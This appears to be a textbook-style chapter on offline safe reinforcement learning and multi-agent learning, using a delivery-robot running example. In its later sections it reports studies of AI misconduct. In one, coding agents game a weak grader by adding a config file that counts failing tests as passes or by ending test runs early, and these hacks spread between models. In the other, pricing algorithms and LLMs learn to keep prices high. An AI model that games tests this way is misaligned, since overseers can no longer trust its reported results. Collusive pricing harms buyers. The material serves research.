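Even when violations are in the data, a learner may not know which actions caused them. A supervisor who presses a stop button marks the moment when a run went wrong but not the earlier decision that led there. Gelo and colleagues train a network to predict, from the start of a run up to step $t$, whether the run will end in a violation. The increase in this prediction becomes the cost of the step:

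$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1}$$

A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the original label, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe run. For a delivery that ends in a bump, the prediction might be 0.05 at the start, 0.2 when the robot enters the corridor, 0.7 when someone opens a door, and 1 at the end. The costs of the four steps are then 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1. If the robot had passed the door safely, negative costs at later steps would have brought the total back to zero. Good predictions make the costs easier to learn from, but even bad ones don't change which policies stay within the budget, because the total for each run stays the same.

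In simulations of motorway driving and a robot arm, this reduced violations roughly fivefold compared with the alternatives. Gelo and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of reward on the motorway, though a small experiment could easily miss one. They also tried several budgets for each method and kept the policy with the fewest violations, which is harder to do without a simulator. They acknowledge that the network learns which situations tend to precede a violation, not which actions cause it. If most bumps happen at lunchtime, the robot may learn to associate lunchtime with bumps without learning to slow down.

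### Budgets tighter than the records

The manager may want a safer robot than any the building has had. Suppose the old robots used the corridor on 80% of trips and caused 0.16 bumps per delivery. A new robot can still meet the budget of 0.1, because the records include detours and it can take them more often. If the old robots had never taken the detour, the new robot could not learn from the records how to meet the budget.

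A robot that imitates only the days on which the old robots met the limit still exceeds it on average. With ten deliveries a day, 51% of the recorded days have at most one bump, but on most of those days the robots met the limit by luck. They still used the corridor on 78% of trips on such days, so a robot that imitates them causes 1.6 bumps a day.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of imitation and seven other existing methods on eight tasks from DSRL, a standard collection of datasets, with a tight budget of 5 units of cost per episode. The paper's own method, O3SRL, is a version of the Lagrangian method that chooses among a few fixed penalty weights (five weights from 0 to 5 in the main tests). After every ten training updates, it adjusts how often it uses each weight, based on a rough value estimate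 from the offline algorithm. It therefore avoids a separate estimate of each policy's cost from old data, which is slow and error-prone. The table gives averages over the eight tasks for six of the nine methods, with costs as multiples of the budget.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 0.51 | 0.16 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.43 | 0.99 | 6 |
| FISOR | 0.37 | 0.54 | 6 |
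| CDT | 0.61 | 2.07 | 2 |
| Imitation of safe runs | 0.46 | 2.03 | 1 |
| BEAR with Lagrangian | 0.46 | 14.54 | 1 |

Policies trained to imitate safe runs exceeded the cost budget on seven tasks. This may be partly because some of the recorded runs were safe only by luck, and partly because small copying errors add up over a run. O3SRL was the only method whose average cost was within budget on every task, but an average over three training runs can hide a failure. On a task with a simulated drone, its average cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs cannot be negative, so these figures imply that two runs had almost no cost and the third had about twice the budget. A developer who trains only one policy offline cannot tell whether it will stay within budget.

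CDT is a sequence model that receives a target reward and a target cost as inputs and imitates recorded runs that match them. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CDT wrongly treats the cost budget as a target instead of a limit. Few recorded runs have a cost close to the budget, so a model given that cost as its target has little to imitate. Their method discards runs over the budget and relabels all the others as if they had started with the full budget. It stayed within limits on 35 of 38 tasks. But like CDT, it selects runs by their outcome, so in a building where bumps depend on chance, it could imitate runs that avoided them only by luck.

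Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, separate the two signals further. They first ignore reward and estimate $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent carries a budget $\delta$ and may take only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$. After each step, the budget becomes

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state. Suppose the robot may cause one bump a day and there is no discount. A corridor trip followed by detours has an expected cost of 0.2, so each corridor trip uses up 0.2 of the budget whether or not the robot bumps anyone. The robot can make five such trips and then has to take the detour. Its expected number of bumps is exactly 1. The proof covers every policy that chooses only permitted actions, so the agent can then maximize reward without a multiplier.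 But the rule is only as good as the cost estimate. If five lucky trips put the corridor's cost at zero, the robot may use it all day.

The method, BCRL, had the following average rewards and costs on the 38 tasks in DSRL, over three budgets per task.

| Method | Safety Gym, 21 tasks | Bullet, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCRL | 0.38 at cost 0.57 | 0.58 at cost 0.67 | 0.69 at cost 0.81 |
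| CAPS | 0.36 at cost 0.76 | 0.57 at cost 0.86 | 0.38 at cost 0.54 |
| LSPC | 0.34 at cost 1.10 | 0.60 at cost 1.01 | 0.74 at cost 1.24 |
| CDT | 0.54 at cost 1.06 | 0.68 at cost 1.04 | 0.42 at cost 0.80 |

BCRL's clearest advantage is in MetaDrive's driving tasks, where it earned far more reward than the other methods that stayed within budget on average. Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on records of real ships in the Singapore Strait. BCRL completed 88% of its voyages and came too close to another ship on 26%, compared with 30% for the recorded ships. Another method, CCAC, had the lowest rate of close encounters, 11%, but never completed a voyage.

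### Testing a policy on old records

The benchmark results above come from running the finished policies in simulators. Without one, the manager has to estimate a new policy's bumps from trips that another policy made. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. If $\pi_b$ is the old policy, a recorded run $i$ with total cost $C_i$ gets the weight $w_i$:

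$$\hat J_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, C_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the old robot used the corridor on 20% of trips and the new one will use it on 50%. Each recorded corridor trip then has a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. If 100 recorded deliveries include 20 corridor trips with four bumps in total, the estimate is $4 \times 2.5/100 = 0.1$ bumps per delivery. This is correct but imprecise, with a standard error of 0.05.

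Long runs make the estimate much worse, because the weights multiply. If each of a day's ten deliveries affects the next, the manager has to weight whole days. A day with ten corridor trips then has a weight of about 9,500, but the old robot had such a day only once in ten million days. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 recorded days contain as much information about the new policy as 12 days of running it. If the old robot never used the corridor, the weight requires division by zero and the method gives no estimate. Other evaluation methods replace the weights with a learned model or value function, which brings back extrapolation error. Chemingui and colleagues call such evaluation "highly unstable".

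A cautious designer can let the algorithm refuse. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed this idea in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019) and named such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user states the limit and an acceptable probability $\delta$ of breaking it. The algorithm must then satisfy

$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_D) \le d\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

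where $\pi_D$ is the policy it returns from dataset $D$. It usually chooses a candidate policy with one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the upper confidence bound on cost is above the limit, it returns no policy.

The separate test matters because the search tends to pick corridors whose records are good by chance. Of the 20 corridors with five trips each, the learner would pick one that happened to have no bumps. Another five trips through that corridor would have only a 33% chance of being free of bumps.

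Returning no policy can be the right answer even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose the test data contain five corridor trips and 20 detours, none with a bump, and the manager does not assume the detour is safe. The evidence is strongest for a robot that mixes the routes in the same proportions as the records, but even for that robot, 25 trips without a bump show with 95% confidence only that the bump rate is at most 0.113. If the limit is 0.1, no mix of the two routes passes at that confidence level. The manager has to collect more data, accept less confidence or keep the old robot. Even a policy that passes is safe only if the bump sensor is accurate and the building stays as it was when the records were made.

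### What to keep in the records

Deleting the ten records of dumped parcels made the faulty reward harmless. Deleting the trips with bumps as well, to teach the robot only from good deliveries, would remove the evidence that the corridor is risky. Of the 500 recorded corridor trips, 400 would remain, all without a bump. A cautious learner would conclude with 95% confidence that the bump rate is below 0.8%, and would use the corridor for every delivery. It would then bump into someone on one trip in five. Pessimism does not prevent this, because the corridor seems to have plenty of data.

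Li and colleagues removed every step with a cost from the datasets of a safety benchmark and trained two strongly pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The algorithms performed about as well as the best specialized methods, and costs were generally low except in tasks where the robot had to move in a circle. Xue and colleagues got much worse results from other algorithms trained on data without violations, but did not test these two.

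The difference may partly come from how pessimistic the algorithms were, but it also matters which steps the filter removes. The theorem by Li and colleagues assumes that next states occur as often in the data as in reality. If the filter keeps the step that leads into a bump and deletes only what follows, the learner can learn that the corridor sometimes leads out of the data, and its pessimism makes it avoid the corridor. If the filter deletes the whole trip, the records no longer show the danger. A manager who distrusts the reward can therefore leave out behaviour that the robot should not copy, but to teach the robot a limit, the manager has to keep the accidents in the records or describe them in some other way.

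## Several learning agents

Suppose the manager buys a second delivery robot that learns alongside the first. A route that worked well last week may work badly today, even though the building hasn't changed.

### From best policies to equilibria

In a Markov game with $n$ agents, the expected return of agent $i$ is a function of everyone's policies, $J_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. A policy can be best against particular policies of the other agents without being best against all of them. Researchers therefore usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone:

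$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$.

An equilibrium can be a poor result even when all the agents have the same reward function. Suppose two robots have to carry a heavy parcel together. They earn 12 if both go to the lift, 8 if both go to the stairs, and nothing if they go to different places. Two robots that have learned to meet at the stairs are in equilibrium, because either one would earn nothing by going to the lift alone.

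The simplest way to train several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) explains that a single agent using Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns action values, will eventually find the best policy in a fixed environment if it explores enough. The paper adds that when the other agents are learning too, no general result guarantees that the agents will settle on stable policies, or that they will be in equilibrium if they do.

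### One reward for a team

Suppose each robot earns 12 points minus one for each minute it takes. A robot that drives carefully takes four minutes and earns 8 points. A robot that drives fast saves two minutes but forces the other robot to stop and wait for three.

| Robot A | Robot B | A's own reward | B's own reward | Team reward | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
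| Fast | Careful | 10 | 5 | 15 | −1 |
| Careful | Fast | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Fast | Fast | 7 | 7 | 14 | −1 |

If both robots belong to the manager, the team reward is the right one, and it is highest when both drive carefully. But robot A can't determine from a team reward of 15 whether it or its partner drove badly. Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward is called credit assignment.

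Credit assignment gets harder as the team grows. Suppose ten robots share a building, and each robot that drives fast delays one other and so lowers the team reward by 1 point. If the other nine robots each drive fast at random half the time, their driving gives the team reward a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Robot A would need 18 careful deliveries and 18 fast ones to estimate the effect of its own driving with a standard error of half a point. With 100 robots, it would need 198 of each.

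A difference reward removes this noise. It compares the team reward $G$ with what the team would have earned if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ and the others had acted as they did:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i})$$

With careful driving as the default, robot A gets 0 for driving carefully and −1 for driving fast, whatever robot B does. The subtracted term doesn't depend on A's action, so a change in it that raises $D_i$ raises the team reward by the same amount.

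A simulator or a learned model has to estimate the subtracted term, but the estimate need not be exact. If it is 2 points too low, A gets 2 for driving carefully and 1 for driving fast, so careful driving still earns more. The error matters only if it varies with A's own action. But difference rewards inherit any flaw in $G$. If the team reward counts parcels dumped at the nearest door as deliveries, each robot gets full credit for dumping them.

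### Separate rewards that are each correct

Now suppose the two robots belong to rival courier companies, and each robot's reward correctly measures what its own company's customers want. Driving fast earns robot A 2 extra points whether B drives carefully or fast, and vice versa. Both robots therefore drive fast and earn 7 points each, although both companies would prefer the 8 each would earn if both drove carefully. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent's best choice leads to a result they all like less than another available one.

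Neither company can solve this by correcting its reward, because both rewards are already correct. The robots have not exploited a loophole or learned the wrong goal.

Robots that meet repeatedly and remember what happened can do better. Suppose each one drives carefully until the other drives fast, and drives fast from then on. A robot that drives fast first gains 2 points once and loses 1 point on every later delivery. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the later losses total $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ points, so driving fast first gains nothing overall if $\gamma$ is at least 2/3.

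Here the threat of retaliation benefits everyone, but if the agents are sellers and the threat keeps their prices high, it harms the buyers, who have no agent in the game.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

Calvano and colleagues tested whether learning programs would reach such an arrangement without being instructed to. In their simulation, two firms repeatedly set prices at the same time. Each firm used a Q-learning program whose input was both firms' prices from the previous period and whose reward was its own firm's profit. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of about 1.93. They could communicate only through their prices.

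The researchers measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. When the programs gave little weight to future profit, with a discount factor of 0.35, the figure fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse set of prices.

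To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's profit in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

### What keeps the prices high

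In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw "no immediate reason for alarm". They argued that the programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm, and that the experiment commits all competitors to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had already acknowledged that learning was slow. With typical settings, their programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier.

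Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question the punishment itself. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, then stopped the learning and examined the finished policies. Prices were again high, on average two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A forced one-period cut again led to a price war and was unprofitable for 92% of the pairs. But several other results are hard to reconcile with a learned punishment:

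- A forced price rise set off the same kind of price war in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- The researchers also wrote a rival that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then competed forever. Within four periods, 77% of the trained programs had undercut it.
- When programs from different pairs met, the average price was only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.
- The best possible plan against a partner's finished policy raised profit by 17.5% on average.

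The two studies partly disagree about what the same behaviour shows. In 92% of the 2020 study's sessions, prices returned to their usual level from any starting point. Calvano and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after a disruption. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same behaviour in 89% of their pairs, but point out that such a pair will return to high prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence that the programs recognize cheating.

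The studies also differ on whether the programs were in equilibrium. About half the sessions in the 2020 study passed a test for it, but both programs played an exact best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs in the later study. Differences in training explain part of this. In five pairs trained with a stopping rule like the 2020 study's, the best plan still gained 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test checked only single price changes, whereas the profitable plans keep deviating.

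*Learning to Charge More* (2025) offers a theory that fits the later results. Once the programs stop experimenting, their prices lock in, and they never learn what undercutting would earn. On this account, prices stay high because no program tries the right price cut, not because a threat makes it unprofitable.

Buyers pay the same in either case. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) therefore treats collusion as a narrower category than anti-competitive pricing. But the cause affects the remedy. If high prices depend on a particular pair of programs, replacing one should lower prices, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched their programs and let them keep learning, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered.

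These findings may not carry over to other algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that Q-learning is common in real pricing. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) also found high prices with two algorithms based on neural networks. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), such programs lowered their prices when a rival did but generally accepted its price rises. The simpler programs mostly did not distinguish between cuts and rises.

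Language models also remove the objection about speed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked models to set prices and maximize long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and the 2026 version of the paper reports the same for GPT-5.2. Small changes in the instructions affected prices and profits. Repeating that the goal was long-term profit brought the models' profits close to the monopoly level. Mentioning that a lower price could increase sales led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

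The researchers also paused some simulations and replaced a model's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, which is evidence that concern about price wars helped cause the high prices. The pattern of prices was consistent with reward and punishment, so the doubts about punishment in Q-learning don't settle whether language models use it.

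### Hacks that spread between agents

In the pricing studies, each agent's reward was correct, but when a reward is flawed, one agent's way of exploiting it can spread to others. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that write programs.

They first gave small models documents about how the test software worked, then trained them with reinforcement learning using a grader that could be fooled. Two of these models served as the sources of the hacks. One mostly added a configuration file that made failing tests count as passes, and the other mostly ended the test run early with a success signal. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak grader and failed a strict one.

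They then showed the source's passing programs to other models without this training, as examples from a teammate. In another test, the source wrote a plan for the other model to carry out. The table gives the share of hacks when the source was the model that used configuration files.

| Model | First attempt, 3 examples | First attempt, 10 examples | After a failed first attempt, 10 examples | Following the source's plan |
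|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 77% | 81% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 85% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 17% | 44% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 41% | 9% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 25% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 41% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the third covers only tasks on which the first attempt failed and the last counts a task if any attempt contained a hack. Still, they show that one test can miss a weakness that another reveals. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a hack on its first attempt but did so in a quarter of the cases where that attempt failed. Llama almost never copied a hack from code but often carried out a plan that contained one. With a planner that had not learned to hack, the rate was at most 1% for every model.

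Hu and colleagues also passed hacks along chains in which each agent saw only the previous agent's passing programs. When hacks are rare, their share grows at each step if

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0} > 1$$

Here $k$ is the number of examples, $\theta_1$ is the chance that an agent hacks when exactly one example is a hack, and $u_0$ is its chance of passing when none is a hack. With $k = 5$, $\theta_1 = 0.06$ and $u_0 = 0.2$, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5 and hacks spread. If the tasks are easier and $u_0$ is 0.6, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.5 and hacks die out, because honest solutions crowd them out of the examples. In the experiments, hacks tended to fade on the full set of tasks but persisted or grew in several chains on hard tasks. In one set of chains, the comments in the code gave increasingly persuasive justifications for the hack.

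A hacking agent can do harm even if no other agent copies it. Several models that assigned tasks to a team gave more work to the hacking agent, probably because its record of passed tests looked good. A separate model that reviewed each program blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they saw that the program had passed the weak grader. Reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. The experiment doesn't show how often hacking would arise naturally, because the researchers gave the source models the knowledge they needed to hack.

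A 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, offers a wider classification. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to achieve it, from conflict, in which agents with different goals harm one another. It treats collusion separately because the problem is the agents' cooperation itself. The robots at the stairs are an example of miscoordination, the speeding couriers of conflict, and the pricing programs of collusion. The report also lists risk factors that arise in groups of agents, including network effects and selection pressures. The spread of hacks along a chain is a network effect, and giving more tasks to an agent with inflated scores is a selection pressure. Checking each agent's reward separately would miss both.

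### Two robots in one corridor

Testing each robot separately can also miss a broken safety limit. Suppose the manager closes the corridor to people, so one robot can use it without bumps. If both robots use it during the same round of deliveries, they bump into each other with probability 0.4. The corridor still earns 10 and the detour 6, and the manager allows the pair 0.1 expected bumps per round.

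Each robot passes any test that it takes alone. A robot could make 29 trips through the corridor, or 2,900, without a bump while the other is parked. But if robot A uses the corridor with probability $p$ and robot B independently uses it with probability $q$, then

$$\text{total reward} = 12 + 4p + 4q, \qquad \text{expected bumps} = 0.4\,p\,q$$

| How the robots choose | A's reward | B's reward | Total | Expected bumps |
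|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always use the corridor | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Each tosses its own coin | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.1 |
| They take turns | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| A always uses the corridor, B never does | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| A always uses the corridor, B does a quarter of the time | 10 | 7 | 17 | 0.1 |

Taking turns earns as much as tossing separate coins and avoids every bump, but the robots have to agree on whose turn it is. With independent choices, they can reach the highest total within the budget, 17, only if one of them gets most of the benefit. With a shared schedule, they could both use the corridor in a quarter of the rounds and take turns in the others. Each would then earn 8.5, with the same 0.1 bumps.

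The manager could instead give each robot its own limit that it can keep without knowing what the other does. In the worst case the other robot is always in the corridor, so each robot may use it a quarter of the time. If both follow this rule, they cause only 0.025 bumps per round and earn 14 points in total. Each robot's limit is easy to check, but together they earn 2 points less than they would by taking turns.

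### Who has to give way

A shared limit allows better results, but it doesn't determine which agent gives way. In a constrained Markov game, researchers usually define an equilibrium as a set of policies in which every agent stays within its limits and no agent could gain by switching to another policy that also stays within them. For the two robots, every pair of shares with $pq = 0.25$ is such an equilibrium. If A always uses the corridor, B can use it at most a quarter of the time, and vice versa. Both results meet the limit equally well, so the outcome may depend on which robot learned first.

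A penalty is more useful here than it was for the single robot. If each robot loses more than 10 points for a bump, each does better by taking the detour whenever the other is in the corridor. There is then an equilibrium with no bumps, in which one robot uses the corridor and the other takes the detour. But the penalty does not determine which robot gets the corridor, and if it is below 10 points, both robots use the corridor every time.

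Some constrained games have no equilibrium, because every combination of policies gives at least one agent a reason to change. Suppose robot A is not allowed to cause any bumps. Robot B, an inspection robot, has no limit on bumps and earns a point whenever it is on the same route as A. If B never uses the corridor, A should always use it, but then B should follow. If B uses the corridor even occasionally, A has to stay out, and then B should stay out too.

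If A may cause 0.1 bumps instead, an equilibrium exists in which each robot uses the corridor half the time. Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz proved more generally in 2000 that a finite constrained Markov game has an equilibrium if every agent can stay strictly within its limits whatever the others do. Robot A can always stay strictly below a limit of 0.1 by taking the detour, but no policy can stay strictly below a limit of zero because the number of bumps can't be negative.

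Lagrange multipliers are also less reliable with several agents, because there can be a duality gap between the Lagrangian's value and the best feasible result. Suppose the manager now requires each robot to use the corridor for at least half its deliveries and wants as few bumps as possible. Robots that choose independently cause at least $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.1$ bumps per round, but the Lagrangian's best value is zero.

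Zero is the right answer for robots that take turns. The Lagrangian gives the same answer for independent robots, because for any fixed multipliers some pair of definite choices is optimal, such as A in the corridor and B on the detour. Robots that take turns switch between two such pairs. Independent robots that mix the same choices will sometimes both be in the corridor, so a manager who trusted the multiplier would wrongly expect no bumps. Ziyi Chen, Yi Zhou and Heng Huang proved in 2024 that this kind of gap can occur even when all the agents share one reward.

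### Learning together within a limit

A robot can follow a safe learning rule correctly and still exceed a shared budget if the other robot changes its policy at the same time. Suppose both robots use the corridor 40% of the time, which causes 0.064 bumps per round. Each correctly calculates that it could raise its share to 62.5% and stay within the budget of 0.1 if the other stayed at 40%, because $0.4 \times 0.625 \times 0.4 = 0.1$. If both do so at once, they cause 0.156 bumps per round and exceed the budget.

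Kushwaha and colleagues describe safe multi-agent learning as a young field with many open problems. One algorithm they name is multi-agent constrained policy optimization (MACPO), which Shangding Gu and colleagues developed from the single-agent method CPO. In MACPO the agents update one after another, and each takes account of the changes that earlier agents have just made. If robot A goes first, it moves to 62.5%. That uses up the budget, so robot B stays at 40% and the pair causes exactly 0.1 bumps. The agents update in a new random order each round.

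Gu and colleagues proved that an idealized version of MACPO never lowers the expected reward and stays within every limit at each update, provided it starts within them. They tested a practical version on simulated robots whose joints they divided among several agents. It stayed within the limits and earned rewards comparable to those of strong existing methods. As with CPO, the practical version relies on estimates and approximations that the proof does not cover. It also requires the agents to train together and share information about their updates, which rival companies may refuse to let their robots do.

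### Shields that need to communicate

A shield outside the policies can prevent bumps however the robots learn, but it has to check their actions together. If each robot has its own shield that checks only whether the corridor is empty, both shields can allow a trip at the same moment. If each shield instead blocks the corridor whenever the other robot might enter, both robots may always take the detour and earn 12 in total.

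In 2021 Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed two kinds of shield for several learning agents. A central shield checks all the proposed actions together and changes any unsafe combination. If both robots always choose the corridor, it can let them through in turn, and they earn 16 without a bump. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten robots and two routes, a central shield has to consider 1,024 combinations in every state. The second kind divides the environment among several shields, each checking only the agents in its part. Neighbouring shields have to coordinate when an agent moves from one part to another.

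Both arrangements depend on communication. Suppose both robots always want the corridor, and the message saying whose turn it is gets lost in 5% of rounds. If a robot that receives no message goes ahead, both robots enter in those rounds. They earn 16.2 in total but cause 0.02 bumps per round. If a robot that receives no message takes the detour instead, they earn 15.8 and cause no bumps. The budget of 0.1 allows either rule, but a ban on all bumps allows only the detour rule.

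Robots that follow a fixed timetable don't need to exchange messages. Robot A could use the corridor in even-numbered rounds and robot B in odd-numbered ones. This works as long as their clocks agree and each robot leaves the corridor on time, but it wastes the corridor whenever the robot whose turn it is has no parcel to deliver.
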